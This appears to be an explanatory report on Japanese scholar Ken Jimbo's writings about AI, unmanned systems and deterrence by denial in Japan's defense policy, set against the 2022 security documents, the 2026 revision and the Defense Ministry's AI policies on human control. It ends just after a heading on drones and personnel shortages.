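# Ken Jimbo on AI and Emerging Technologies in Japan's Defense Policy

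## Ken Jimbo and the defense policy he writes about

Ken Jimbo (born 1974) is a Japanese scholar of international relations at Keio University who works on international security, the Japan–US alliance and Japan's defense policy. He has also advised the Japanese government and helps run a private foundation in Tokyo that hosts policy research. He writes about AI, drones and other new technologies as part of the larger problem of how Japan can deter a much stronger China from using force.

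Jimbo earned his doctorate in media and governance at Keio University. He started his career in 1999 as a research fellow at the Japan Institute of International Affairs, later directed research at the Japan Forum on International Relations, and joined the Keio faculty in 2005. He has been a full professor since 2018, according to the website of Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute.

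Jimbo served in government between 2018 and 2020, according to the Institute of Geoeconomics' profile *Ken Jimbo*. He was Senior Advisor to the National Security Secretariat, the office that coordinates foreign and defense policy for the prime minister, and in 2020 he was also Special Advisor to the minister of defense. The Cabinet Secretariat's *Peace Frontier Subcommittee: List of Members* (2012) shows that officials had drawn on him earlier. It also lists Kazuto Suzuki, a specialist in science and technology policy who now sits on the panel advising on Japan's next defense documents.

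Since 2022 Jimbo has been managing director of the International House of Japan, a foundation in Tokyo. Its Institute of Geoeconomics also lists him as president of the Asia Pacific Initiative, a think tank within the foundation. In 2026 he became co-director of the Research Institute for Advanced Innovation and GeoStrategy and an associate fellow of Chatham House, and he returned to the Canon Institute for Global Studies, where he had been a fellow from 2011 to 2025. Some of his colleagues at the Institute of Geoeconomics also work on military strategy and emerging technologies, but their publications are not evidence of his views.

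### His texts on defense and technology

Jimbo's views on AI and new military technology come from five texts. AI is the main subject of none of them. In date order they are:

- December 2021: an essay on military technology. It is the only one of the five with technology as its subject, and so the closest to AI.
- December 2022: a paper on Japan's security environment, from the month in which the cabinet adopted the current defense documents. AI is one element in a broad subject.
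- January 2023: an essay on those documents, "Japan's future security lies in a 'denial and competition' strategy". Strategy comes first here, and technology is a means to it.
- May 2023: a two-part interview with Harukata Takenaka for the website Nippon.com. The first part is about the military balance, the budget and long-range missiles, and AI does not come up in it.
- June 2026: an interview with the newspaper *Nikkei*, the only one of the five from after work on the new documents began. AI is again part of a wider argument.

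The Institute of Geoeconomics' page *Ken Jimbo's Research* lists ten recent pieces by him, and none has AI in its title. They cover subjects such as the war in Ukraine, relations with India, Japanese elections and the arms trade.

### The three security documents of December 2022

Most of what Jimbo has written on defense since 2022 assumes some knowledge of three government documents. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida's cabinet adopted all three on 16 December 2022, after officials had held 17 rounds of talks with outside experts. The documents range from general aims to lists of equipment to buy.

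| Document | What the government decides in it | What it replaced |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Strategy | The aims of foreign and security policy for about ten years | The first such strategy, of 2013 |
| National Defense Strategy | Military objectives and the means of reaching them | The National Defense Program Guidelines, which dated back to 1976 |
| Defense Buildup Program | Equipment, personnel and budgets | The five-year Medium-Term Defense Program |

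The best-known number in these documents is the target of spending 2% of gross domestic product (GDP) on defense. Japan had long spent about 1%. Kishida's government planned to spend 43 trillion yen on defense over the five years to fiscal 2027 and to reach 2% by the end of that period. The Defense Ministry's *Report of the Expert Panel on the Fundamental Reinforcement of Defense Capabilities* (2025) explains that the target includes other ministries' spending that supports defense and is based on GDP at the time of adoption. If GDP has grown since then, a budget that meets the target is less than 2% of current GDP. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, who took office in October 2025, brought the target forward to fiscal 2025. The *People's Daily* commentary *Hasty Revision of the "Three Security Documents"* (2026) cites this change as proof of haste.

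The sharpest break with earlier policy was counterstrike capability, the ability to hit targets in an attacker's territory with long-range weapons. Earlier governments had declined to acquire it. Jimbo described it in 2023 as a way to "defend against missiles by striking at enemy bases". The government decided to buy American Tomahawk cruise missiles and to develop and mass-produce its own long-range missiles. It maintains that Japan's posture is still exclusively defensive. Opponents disagree. CCTV News, in *Japan Plans to Revise the "Three Security Documents" Within the Year* (2026), calls the capability effectively offensive, and the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper considers it unconstitutional. The 2025 panel said that any actual counterstrike would also require satellite constellations and better command systems.

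Money and effort go to seven priority areas:

1. standoff defense, meaning missiles that Japan can fire from outside an enemy's reach;
2. integrated air and missile defense;
3. unmanned assets, the government's term for aircraft, vehicles, boats and submarines without a crew;
4. cross-domain operations, which combine land, sea and air with space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum;
5. command and control, and intelligence;
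6. moving forces quickly and protecting civilians;
7. the capacity to keep fighting, including ammunition, fuel and hardened facilities.

The 2025 panel discussed AI, which has no area of its own, mainly under unmanned assets and command and control. The panel said that Japan was behind other countries in unmanned assets and that the ministry should speed up their introduction without waiting for the next National Defense Strategy.

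Jimbo judged the documents favorably. In Takenaka's interview *Turning Point for Japan's Defense Policy*, he called the new National Security Strategy "a watershed in Japan's postwar defense policy". He said that until about 2005, Japanese planners had assumed their side would control the sea and the air. By 2018 the government was planning for the loss of that control, and in his view it first addressed the problem directly in 2022. In the 2010s, he said, the government had worried about a clash over the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, and had discussed strikes on enemy bases almost entirely with North Korea in mind. He saw the new strategy as a program for countering China, with an invasion of Taiwan as the worst case.

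Jimbo estimated that 70 to 80 percent of the strategy concerns what Japan itself intends to do, whereas earlier versions gave equal weight to Japan's own forces, the alliance and other partners. The figure is an impression, since he gave no method of counting. He also noted that Kishida's government told Japanese voters that nothing basic had changed while telling foreign audiences that a great deal had.

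Jimbo called Japan's inferiority to China "structural" and said that the gap kept widening. He concluded that Japan cannot match China's forces and must rely on deterrence by denial, which means making an attack unlikely to succeed. Later budget figures support his premise about the gap. *Rethinking Japan's National Defense*, a Nippon.com article of May 2026 that uses Defense Ministry data, reports that China's annual defense budget has risen by 15.4 trillion yen since 2022 and Japan's by 3.6 trillion. The difference between the two budgets therefore grew by nearly 12 trillion yen, even though Japan made its largest defense effort in decades.

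### The revision of 2026

The government had planned the next revision of the three documents for 2027, and Takaichi moved it up by a year. China's growing forces were the main reason, along with closer military cooperation between Russia, China and North Korea and the new ways of fighting seen in Ukraine.

Officials draft the policy, an expert panel advises them, and the cabinet decides. Takaichi opened the panel's first meeting on 27 April 2026. Its formal terms, set out in the Cabinet Secretariat's *On Holding the Expert Panel to Consider Security from Comprehensive National Power* (2026), date from a September 2022 decision that the government amended a week before the meeting. The prime minister convenes the panel, the members elect their chair, and the Cabinet Secretariat handles the paperwork. The panel's brief covers diplomacy, the economy, technology, intelligence and human resources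 as well as defense. Its agenda includes unmanned assets and the use of AI for command and communication.

The ruling parties have contributed their own proposals. Takaichi's Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) settled its set on 9 June, according to the Communist newspaper *Akahata*'s editorial *Revising the Three Security Documents* (2026), and its junior partner, the Japan Innovation Party, submitted a separate set the same month.

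Kenichiro Sasae, a former ambassador to Washington, chairs the 15-member panel. Its members include a former head of the joint staff, a former top official of the Defense Ministry, and executives from the electronics company NEC and the newspaper *Yomiuri*. Mariko Tsuji of the investigative outlet Tansa objects to this mix in *"The Self-Defense Forces and Civilians Must Be Integrated"* (2026), pointing out that NEC earns money from defense contracts and that *Yomiuri* reports on the policy its president is helping to shape. She also criticizes the government for publishing only summaries of the discussions, without names.

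The minutes omit names, but the Cabinet Secretariat's *Second Meeting: Summary of Proceedings* (2026), which covers the 8 June session, has signed statements by two members attached, Noriko Endo and Kazuto Suzuki. Suzuki, director of the Institute of Geoeconomics, wrote that Japan's main task was to defend itself against an enemy that combines masses of drones with very fast, AI-assisted planning. Jimbo has two close colleagues on the panel, Suzuki and Yuichi Hosoya, who directs research at the Asia Pacific Initiative.

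Jimbo probably has no seat on the panel and comments on the revision from outside, as a former adviser with no current government role. He was not among the 14 members who attended on 8 June, though the panel has 15 members, so he could have been the one absent. Chatham House's list of his posts, which runs into 2026, shows no government position after 2020, but the list is incomplete because it also leaves out the 2012 subcommittee.

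The government showed an outline of the new documents to LDP legislators on 11 November. It plans to make stronger "denial capabilities" a key principle of defense policy and to address new ways of warfare involving AI and drones, according to the news agency Jiji's *Japan to Feature Denial Capabilities in Security Documents* (2026). *Outline of the Three Security Documents Emerges* (2026), from the opposition newspaper *Akahata*, reports that the government wants factories that can mass-produce unmanned weapons in wartime and that it refers to Maven, an AI program that the US military uses in command and control. The government also admits that work on counterstrike capability has only just begun, with the first Japanese-made long-range missiles entering service in 2026 and the first Tomahawks starting to arrive.

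"Denial" is also the key word of Jimbo's 2023 essay, but this is weak evidence of influence because the term is just as prominent in American strategy documents, to which *Akahata* traces it. None of his five texts comments on the outline, since the *Nikkei* interview came five months before it.

As of 5 December 2026, the cabinet has not adopted the new documents, and the December 2022 versions remain in force. The panel has not yet delivered its report. Jiji reported in *Japan Panel to Seek Comprehensive Decision on Nuclear-Powered Submarines* (2026) that the panel's final meeting could come as early as 7 December. According to CCTV News, the government is aiming for completion on 18 December.

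The main unresolved disputes are over nuclear policy and the defense budget. The ruling parties disagree over whether Japan should acquire nuclear-powered submarines and whether it should ever allow American nuclear weapons into the country. The government has proposed nearly 60 trillion yen for the five years from fiscal 2027, about 40% more than the current plan. Negotiators for the two ruling parties agreed on 1 December that this was too little, according to a China News Service article citing the Japanese agency Kyodo, *Japan's Push to Revise the "Three Security Documents" Draws Criticism* (2026).

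## AI, autonomy and human control in warfare

Jimbo's fullest account of AI in warfare is *How Japan should approach military tech competition*, a short essay published in the *Japan Times* on 28 December 2021. He starts from the premise that civilian industry now drives military innovation. Companies develop robotics, AI and quantum computing to compete with one another, but these technologies are dual-use, so armed forces can use them too. The essay describes how this is changing war, then proposes ways to protect and develop such technologies in Japan.

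### Three changes in warfare

Jimbo began by writing that it was becoming more important to combine land, sea and air with newer domains such as space and cyberspace, an approach the 2022 documents call cross-domain operations. He also counted unmanned and autonomous systems among the domains, which is unusual because a drone is equipment that works in one of the other domains. Japan has since changed its command structure to suit this kind of warfare, setting up a Joint Operations Command in March 2025. In *Promoting AI for Command Support and Unmanned Assets* (2026), the Defense Science and Technology Board, which advises the Defense Ministry but does not set official policy, called unified command across all domains the top priority.

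He then described two coexisting time scales. Physical combat is getting faster because AI and better communications let commanders survey the battlefield and direct their forces almost instantly. Cyberattacks and information warfare go on constantly, even in peacetime, and make people's perceptions a battlefield.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began two months after the essay appeared, and it fits this description well. The same advisory board reported in *Changes in the Security Environment as AI Advances* (2026) that false news and large phishing attacks on officials and soldiers began before the fighting. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026), the Defense Ministry noted that American forces used AI to select targets in the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel. The ministry compared the SDF with Japan's ally rather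 than with China, and concluded that the SDF must not fall behind the speed of US decision-making.

The last change is a split in military technology between two kinds of systems, both of which Jimbo thought mattered. Some are expensive and combine many functions, and his examples are next-generation fighter jets, the Aegis naval air-defense system and satellite constellations. Others are cheap and do one thing, such as drones that attack in swarms or disposable supplies from 3D printers.

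In *Directions for Transforming Defense Capabilities* (2026), the Defense Ministry pointed out that Ukraine had destroyed Russian warships and bombers with cheap, attritable drones, meaning ones a force can accept losing. Russia fires cheap attack drones and decoys together with ballistic and cruise missiles. In practice, armies mix cheap and expensive technology more than the word "split" suggests.

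Little of this was new in 2021. Michael Raska's *The AI Wave in Military Affairs*, a chapter from a symposium held the same month, lists much the same technologies: AI, robotics, 3D printing, quantum computing and directed energy. Jimbo's essay reads as a competent summary of what specialists were already discussing.

### The "game-changing" technologies

Jimbo expected three technologies to determine the next generation of warfare: unmanned systems and robotics, high-power energy weapons, and quantum computing. Later events support him on unmanned systems and partly on energy weapons. His paragraph on quantum technology contains mistakes.

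Jimbo wrote that unmanned technology was developing rapidly on land, at sea and in the air, and was changing how armies command their forces, follow a battle and strike at a distance. The war in Ukraine has since confirmed this on a large scale.

Directed energy weapons turn chemical or electrical energy into radiation and focus it on a target to disable or destroy it. Jimbo was most interested in electromagnetic pulses from high-power microwaves. He warned that these could do irreversible damage to information networks and power grids, and that such weapons were fast becoming a military reality. By April 2026, the Defense Science and Technology Board could cite several countries that had defended themselves against drones with microwaves or electromagnetic pulses and with high-power lasers, though shooting down drones is a much smaller task than crippling a power grid. Japan is also researching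 and buying such defenses.

Jimbo mistakenly wrote that "quantum cryptography" makes it possible to decrypt public-key encryption. Public-key encryption protects most internet traffic and relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. A sufficiently large quantum computer could solve these problems quickly and so break the encryption. Quantum cryptography is a defensive technique in which two parties use the quantum properties of light to share a secret key and can detect anyone who listens in. Raska correctly connects it with secure communications. Jimbo's general point still holds, because a quantum computer that could read an enemy's encrypted messages would be a great military advantage.

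He also described quantum computers as machines that process huge amounts of data at high speed, but they are expected to be far faster than ordinary computers only at certain problems, such as factoring and simulating molecules, and no better at many others.

His statement that quantum radars "can even detect stealth aircraft" was premature. A quantum radar produces pairs of linked particles, sends one of each pair toward the target, keeps the other, and compares it with whatever comes back. This makes a faint echo easier to distinguish from background noise. In theory, it helps at most about as much as transmitting four times the energy. A radar's range grows only with the fourth root of its energy, so even a perfect quantum radar of this type could detect targets only about 40% farther away than an ordinary radar transmitting the same energy. As of 2021, researchers had tested the principle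 only in laboratories and over very short distances. There appears to be no public record of a quantum radar detecting a stealth aircraft at a useful range.

Quantum technology has also made little progress in Japan's own defense planning. In *Promoting Defense Use of Quantum Technology* (2026), the Defense Science and Technology Board judged that Japan had not yet studied the technology's military uses enough, although civilian research was progressing steadily.

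### Command with fewer people in the middle

In the essay's most direct statement on human control, Jimbo wrote that if AI continues to automate operations, tactics and fighting, "autonomous command and control mechanisms with minimum middle-rank human intervention" might characterize future military activity.

Middle-ranking officers do most of the work that connects a senior commander with the troops. They collect reports, work out what the enemy is doing, draft options, and turn the commander's decision into orders for particular units. Software can already do part of this. The Defense Science and Technology Board describes Lattice, a system from the American company Anduril, which works roughly as follows:

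1. It merges data from many crewed and uncrewed sensors into a single picture of the battlefield.
2. Image-recognition software identifies possible targets.
3. Predictive models estimate the enemy's intentions, rank the targets and calculate the chances of success.
4. The system proposes targets, and once a decision has been made, it passes the decision on to the weapons.

A system like this can replace much staff work without taking over a human commander's decision about whom to attack. An army could do without most of its middle ranks and still require a general's approval for every strike, or it could keep all its staff officers and field a drone that picks its own targets. Specialists usually distinguish three arrangements: a human "in the loop" must approve each action, a human "on the loop" supervises and can stop the machine, and a human "out of the loop" has no part in the action.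 Jimbo's sentence is about which ranks take part in command and does not place his future army in any of these categories.

The two questions are still connected in practice, because officers in the middle also check what goes up to the commander. Suppose software proposes 300 targets in five hours and one person has to approve them all. That person has a minute for each and little independent information to check the proposals against. The approval could become a formality even though a human remains in the loop. Jimbo did not discuss this problem.

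Jimbo's sentence is a cautious forecast, qualified by "if" and "might." The surrounding text does not indicate whether he would welcome or fear such a development. Elsewhere in the essay, he urged Japan to put emerging technologies to military use faster, but he did not recommend any particular degree of autonomy.

*Mission Command for Networked Forces*, by Shigeo Kikuchi of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, gives reasons to doubt Jimbo's forecast. The US Army and Marine Corps have long practiced "mission command", in which superiors set the goal and subordinates decide how to reach it. The Navy and Air Force had been moving toward central control as their networks improved, but they adopted mission command too, because they expect China or Russia to attack their communications in a war and want cut-off units to keep functioning. This approach needs capable mid-level officers,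 which is the opposite of what Jimbo predicted. However, Kikuchi also found that the new American operating concepts depend on close coordination between domains, which favors central control.

Japan is at an early stage in this area. Its Joint Staff and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries began work on new command software in fiscal 2024. The Defense Science and Technology Board expected the software to enter use at the end of fiscal 2026 and the individual services to begin trials only after that.

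### No stated view on autonomous weapons

Searches in English and Japanese found no statement by Jimbo on lethal autonomous weapons or rules for military AI. The 2021 essay discusses neither, and his 2026 remarks on AI concern the speed of decisions. It is therefore unknown whether he would support a treaty, looser rules or none.

In March 2019, before Jimbo wrote the essay, Japanese ambassador Nobushige Takamizawa told a meeting in Geneva that Japan had not developed fully autonomous weapons and had no plans to do so, the Associated Press (2019) reported. He also saw advantages in autonomous weapons under human oversight, such as saving labor and reducing collateral damage. These are the government's views, and nothing Jimbo has published shows whether he shares them.

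### From the 2024 AI policy to the Defense AI Vision

The Defense Ministry has been working on AI since the mid-2010s, according to Hinata Yamaguchi (2026), but issued its first general AI policy only on 2 July 2024. Haruka Tomida, a ministry official writing in a personal capacity, described it in *Artificial Intelligence for the Defence of Japan* (2025). The policy named seven priority areas: detecting and identifying targets, gathering and analyzing information, command and control, logistics, unmanned assets, cybersecurity and paperwork. Tomida acknowledged that the United States, Britain and France had published such policies several years earlier. She thought the commitment to keeping a "human in the loop" could calm public worries, and considered excessive caution a strategic disadvantage as long as the ministry could manage the safety risks reasonably well.

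In June 2025 Japan's defense ministry added a guideline for research and development on equipment that contains AI. Officials classify each project as high-risk or low-risk based on how much the AI influences the weapon's destructive power. High-risk projects must pass a legal review, which checks that they comply with international law and keep humans in control, and the ministry cancels those that fail, according to The Defense Post's *Japan Sets Hard Line on Military AI*. Some of the work began before the guideline. The official English summary, *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025), lists an AI project for unmanned aircraft from fiscal 2022 and an unmanned submarine project from fiscal 2019.

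The Defense AI Vision of 27 November 2026 replaces the 2024 policy. Defense Minister Shinjiro Koizumi explained that the ministry would not hesitate to revise a policy after only two years because AI changes so quickly, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan Defense Ministry to Release AI Guidelines at End-Nov* (2026). The fullest account of the new document is *Defense Ministry's New AI Guidelines* (2026), from the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun. The ministry sets out five principles:

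1. Humans make the decisions and bear the responsibility.
2. The ministry uses AI responsibly and in line with laws and rules.
3. AI must be safe, reliable, transparent and accountable.
4. The ministry secures the ability to keep using the technology and data it needs, on its own terms.
5. Projects start from the mission, and the ministry introduces and improves AI quickly.

The new policy differs from the 2024 one mainly in its ambition. Under the older policy, people identified a problem and then used AI to solve it. The ministry now wants to move beyond individual applications and change how the SDF use their capabilities as a whole. Hiroaki Kojima (2026), in *Why Is the Defense Ministry in a Hurry to Use AI?*, found the 2024 policy somewhat restrained by comparison and linked the change to AI-driven cyberattacks and the use of AI in the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. The ministry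 also cites Japan's shrinking population and the SDF's need to get more out of limited people, time and money.

The wording on human control has also changed, from "human involvement must be ensured" in the 2024 policy to "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility" in the new text. *Japan Defence Ministry's new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026), a Kyodo report in The Straits Times, describes the new language as stronger. It is stronger on responsibility but may be weaker on approval, because the ministry also wants to move away from having people merely check what an AI produces. Instead, people are to set the system's purpose and the limits of its authority, supervise it according to the risk, and step in when necessary. This is closer to human-on-the-loop control, in which a commander can be fully responsible for a machine without approving each thing it does, than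 to human-in-the-loop control.

For command and control, however, the ministry rules out letting AI make the decisions. AI is to sort information and narrow the options so that commanders can decide faster. The ministry also plans training against "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too readily. Nihon Jiji Shimbun adds that commanders should be able to see, as far as possible, the assumptions and data behind a proposal. This policy would automate much of the staff work in Jimbo's forecast, but commanders would still make the decisions. It does not settle how many middle-ranking officers the SDF would still need.

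The ministry repeats that Japan does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons that are beyond human involvement. This is a statement of intent about development, not a legal ban, and its scope depends on what counts as involvement. If a soldier launches a drone into an area and the drone then picks its own human targets, a person was involved in the launch but not in the choice of targets. The ministry has left it to a later implementation plan to specify which missions require human supervision and at what stage. At a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026, governments could not agree to open negotiations on legally binding rules for autonomous weapons, but the drafting of a text of rules will continue until 2028, Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports.

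The fourth principle is about dependence on suppliers. "Autonomy" here means the ministry's freedom to choose, change and switch off AI systems, not the autonomy of machines. Before signing a contract, the ministry is supposed to check that it can take its data and specifications elsewhere when the contract ends. Kojima considers this the most notable part of the document and a hard standard to meet, since American companies dominate the market and the ministry wants its systems to work closely with those of the US military. The ministry accepts that it will not produce everything in Japan. The Defense Science and Technology Board had gone further in April, recommending that Japan develop and manage its command software itself and arguing that a country should not leave the center of its military decision-making to others.

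## Unmanned systems in a strategy of denial

Jimbo bases his case for unmanned systems on his view that Japan cannot match China's forces and must rely on denial. He therefore concludes that Japan should choose forces that can disrupt an invasion far from its shores, and he values drones and AI to the extent that they serve that purpose.

### The spending gap

Jimbo's December 2022 paper, *Changes in the Security Environment Surrounding Japan*, contains the projections behind his premise. He took the International Monetary Fund's forecasts of each country's gross domestic product (GDP) and assumed that each government would keep spending the same share of GDP on defense as it had recently, 1.9% for China and 0.9% for Japan. The table compares his figures, in billions of US dollars, with estimates of actual spending in 2025 from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI,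 2026).

| Year | China | Japan | Japan as a share of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 105.5 | 54.7 | 52% |
| 2020 | 258.0 | 52.0 | 20% |
| 2025, Jimbo's projection | 427.1 | 57.2 | 13% |
| 2025, actual | 336 | 62.2 | 19% |
| 2030, Japan at 0.9% of GDP | 612.1 | 64.4 | 11% |
| 2030, Japan at 2% of GDP | 612.1 | 143.2 | 23% |

The last row follows from his table but does not appear in it. If $64.4 billion is 0.9% of Japan's GDP in 2030, then 2% is about $143 billion. In his January 2023 essay, Jimbo wrote that even at 2% Japan would spend only "a fifth" of what China spends, but the share is slightly higher according to his figures.

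By 2025 the gap between Chinese and Japanese military spending was smaller than Jimbo had projected. China spent about 21% less than his figure and Japan 9% more. SIPRI also finds that between 2016 and 2025 spending rose in real terms by 62% in China and 61% in Japan. The absolute gap therefore widened, but Japan's spending stayed at roughly a fifth of China's. Jimbo had expected it to fall toward a tenth if policy did not change.

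His 2030 figures for Japan are probably too high, because they assume a GDP of nearly $7.2 trillion. SIPRI's data imply a GDP of about $4.4 trillion in 2025, lower mainly because the yen has lost so much value, and 2% of that would be $89 billion. SIPRI puts Japan's actual spending at 1.4% of GDP, but Mari Yamaguchi (2026) reports in *Japan to beef up its defense with drones, AI and missiles* that it is about 2% by the government's own method of counting.

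None of this puts Japan close to parity with China. *A New Defense Strategy of Sustained Denial and Strategic Depth*, by five Institute of Geoeconomics researchers not including Jimbo, gives equipment figures that support him. Kakihara, Ogi, Inoue and colleagues (2026) count more than 1,000 Chinese launchers for missiles that can reach Japan, and about five times as many Chinese fighters as Japanese ones. China builds about 120 J-20 stealth fighters a year, enough to equal Japan's entire fighter fleet about every three years.

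### Denial at a distance

A weaker state might still deter a stronger one by making an attack less likely to succeed. In a simple model, an attacker goes ahead if *p* × *V* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance of success, *V* the value of the prize and *C* the expected losses. Deterrence by punishment raises *C* by threatening retaliation, while deterrence by denial lowers *p*. Japan would find it difficult to punish a country as large as China, but an invasion by sea is complicated and can fail at many points.

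Jimbo's reasoning is similar, though he did not use this model. He wrote that the defender should study the enemy's "theory of victory", its plan for turning military action into the result it wants, and then make the enemy unable to carry it out. To invade Taiwan, China would have to control the sea and the air, ship an army across the strait and keep it supplied. Japan would not have to defeat China's armed forces as a whole to prevent this. Jimbo told Takenaka that denial can work against an adversary "five or seven times stronger", but did not explain how he got those numbers.

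In the December 2022 paper, he called for a "theater denial strategy", which means disrupting enemy operations across the whole region instead of waiting for forces to approach Japan. Long-range strike is key to this strategy. The following month, in *Japan's future security lies in a 'denial and competition' strategy*, he wrote that theater denial requires forces that operate farther offshore, land-based command systems, and the ability to attack the enemy's strategic bases.

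Attacks on bases make denial harder to distinguish from punishment. A missile fired at a Chinese port to stop an invasion fleet may look to Beijing like the start of a wider attack on China. In the second part of his interview, *Bolstering Standoff Capabilities and Japan-US Alliance* (2023), Jimbo expected long-range weapons to help Japan control escalation on its own in smaller conflicts. He also warned that escalation would be harder to control if Japan, the United States and South Korea each struck North Korea separately.

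Jimbo's best-known example is about Taiwan. He told Takenaka that with a thousand or more missiles in Kyushu and Okinawa, Japan could attack Chinese landing craft, and China would have to plan for Japanese as well as American intervention. He imagined China sending "millions" of troops, which is an exaggeration, since its armed forces have only about two million active members. The government said it wanted missiles with a range of at least 1,000 kilometers, but Jimbo noted that defense officials kept mentioning 1,500 to the press, which is about the distance from central Kyushu to the middle of the Taiwan Strait. Okinawa is only about 850 kilometers from the strait, but missiles there are also closer to China's own weapons.

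Jimbo added the condition that the missile sites survive. Suppose Japan has 1,000 missiles, half of them survive China's first strikes, and one in five of the survivors hits a ship. That makes 100 hits, which could wreck a landing. If only a tenth of the missiles survive, there are 20 hits. Protecting launchers, by moving them around or hiding them in tunnels, can therefore matter as much as buying more missiles.

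Japan must also find the ships. Kakihara and colleagues expect China to destroy many of Japan's radar stations and early-warning aircraft at the start of a war. Drones could take over part of the search, and armed drones could join the attack, but cheap ones are slow for the distances involved. A propeller-driven attack drone flying at 180 kilometers an hour needs almost five hours to get from Okinawa to the strait. In that time, a ship moving at 15 knots covers about 130 kilometers. The drone must therefore either receive new target data in flight, over links that China will try to jam, or find the ship by itself.

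### Denial now, competition later

In the January 2023 essay, Jimbo combined denial with a competitive strategy, a long-term effort to make a rival spend on areas where it is weak. Denial is meant to preserve the status quo for about ten years, while competition is meant to wear down China's advantage over a longer period so that the region is more stable in the 2030s. He compared this to companies trying to secure an advantage in a market, and thought Japan could gain time by leading in next-generation technologies.

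He named three Chinese weaknesses: protecting warships against air attack, hunting submarines, and landing troops in an operation that combines several services. Small weapons such as missiles and "unmanned vehicles" would put large Chinese ships at risk. If China responded by spending heavily to defend its fleet, it would have less to spend in areas where it is strong.

Jimbo conceded that Japan could hardly regain an advantage in conventional land, sea and air forces, but he saw a chance of an asymmetric advantage in undersea warfare, mainly with submarines, and in electronic warfare. He also wanted Japan to combine space, cyber, unmanned and directed-energy weapons.

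This argument is weakest in assuming that Japan can lead in these areas. Kakihara and colleagues, who cite Jimbo's essay when they discuss denial, point out that China is already ahead in many of them. In their view, drones, AI and cross-domain operations are now standard for a modern military, so Japan needs them but gains no special advantage from having them. They recommend buying these systems in larger numbers and making more use of Japan's geography, including islands where missile units can hide and deep water where submarines can.

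Even the undersea advantage may not last. The same researchers believe that Japan and the United States are still ahead in the Philippine Sea, but that China has probably made much of the East China Sea contested by laying seabed sensors. They expect China to have about 80 submarines by around 2035, roughly half of them nuclear-powered.

This objection weakens the case for Jimbo's competitive strategy more than the case for denial. A Japanese drone can help sink a landing ship even if China owns many more drones, because Japan only has to stop China from getting an army across the water. To win a long competition, however, Japan must make China spend disproportionately, and China can do the same to Japan. In the Iran war, according to Kakihara and colleagues, some defenders had to use interceptors that cost 60 to 70 times as much as the Iranian drones they shot down. Japan also relies mostly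 on expensive interceptors, and China could build far more cheap drones than Iran.

Jimbo himself has criticized one claim for denial in the government's National Defense Strategy, that Japanese and American capabilities together can deter attempts to change the status quo by force across the Indo-Pacific. He told Takenaka that this was "rather self-important" and asked how these forces could prevent a border clash between China and India. Denial works against a particular operation in a particular place, so the claim is much more plausible for Taiwan than for the whole region.

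### Unmanned systems on three fronts

Jimbo also valued unmanned systems for their versatility. Japan faces China, North Korea and Russia, whose forces differ, and he doubted that it had the money and people to fight on all three fronts at once. In the December 2022 paper, he therefore recommended capabilities useful against any of them: ground-based radar, surveillance that draws on satellite data, wide-area missile defense, mobile troops and "the active introduction of unmanned systems".

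Jimbo gave more detail in a sixth text, *Challenges for Japan's Defense Policy*, a four-page paper in Japanese that he submitted to the Finance Ministry's fiscal council in October 2022. He argued that Japan should actively consider unmanned systems and robotics because it has long borders, a vast maritime zone and a shrinking supply of recruits. He wanted many more drones for the air force, mainly for surveillance, and unmanned submarines for the navy. Other possible uses included distinguishing real warheads from decoys, responding to intruding aircraft, moving supplies, triaging casualties and providing disaster relief.

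This paper goes further on autonomy than Jimbo's 2021 essay. He wrote that AI and robotics might remove humans from the decision loop in military systems, leading to autonomous operations and even battles between robots. He called this a "battlefield singularity". Like his earlier remark about middle-ranking officers, this is a forecast, and he neither welcomed it nor proposed limits.

The October paper is also less radical about conventional forces than his December paper. In October he wanted more high-performance fighters so that Japan could win and keep control of the air in the main areas of operations, but in December he wrote that Japan could not buy enough advanced fighters and large destroyers to balance China's numbers. The two positions are compatible if the fighters are meant for a limited area, but he did not say how Japan should divide its money between fighters and drones.

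By May 2023 he was treating unmanned weapons and AI as investments in Japan's future core capabilities, distinct from spending to make better use of existing equipment. He told Takenaka that people should check the Defense Ministry's budget requests every year to see whether it was making these investments.

### Force design in 2026

Jimbo gave his most recent views to *Nikkei* on 10 June 2026, the day after the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) approved its proposals for the new security documents. He thought their most important element was a qualitative change in how Japan fights, centered on AI, unmanned systems and networking. The party wanted the SDF to introduce attritable drones and make the battlefield visible to commanders as part of a single effort.

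Jimbo also said Japan should introduce AI in earnest and make faster and better decisions as battlefield conditions change. He cited Ukraine, which uses a range of technologies to follow the fighting and feeds back the most effective methods within days.

The Defense Ministry describes the same process in *Direction of Defense Capability Transformation (2)* (2026). Ukrainian front-line units send data from their drones to the developers, who update the drones repeatedly in a very short time. Ukraine had reportedly collected two million hours of battlefield drone video by late 2024. Japan can copy how Ukraine organizes this but has no comparable combat data. Rapid feedback also does not guarantee an advantage, because Russia has been adapting too, as Kakihara and colleagues note.

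Jimbo's other main theme was endurance. He said that convincing an opponent that Japan would not give in if a war dragged on was central to deterrence. Japan would need larger stocks of ammunition, parts and fuel, and the factories to replace them. He had mentioned supplies in his 2023 essay but gave them much more weight in 2026. An attacker who cannot win quickly may still expect to win slowly, and large stocks support denial by reducing that hope.

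Kakihara and colleagues reached a similar conclusion a month later and called it "sustained denial". They also recommended slimming down intermediate headquarters so that the SDF can use AI effectively in command, which resembles Jimbo's 2021 forecast. Jimbo has not publicly endorsed their proposals.

### Drones and the shortage of personnel

Two other experts commented on the LDP proposals in the same *Nikkei* article. Neither was replying to Jimbo, but both raised a problem with expecting machines to make up for a shortage of recruits.

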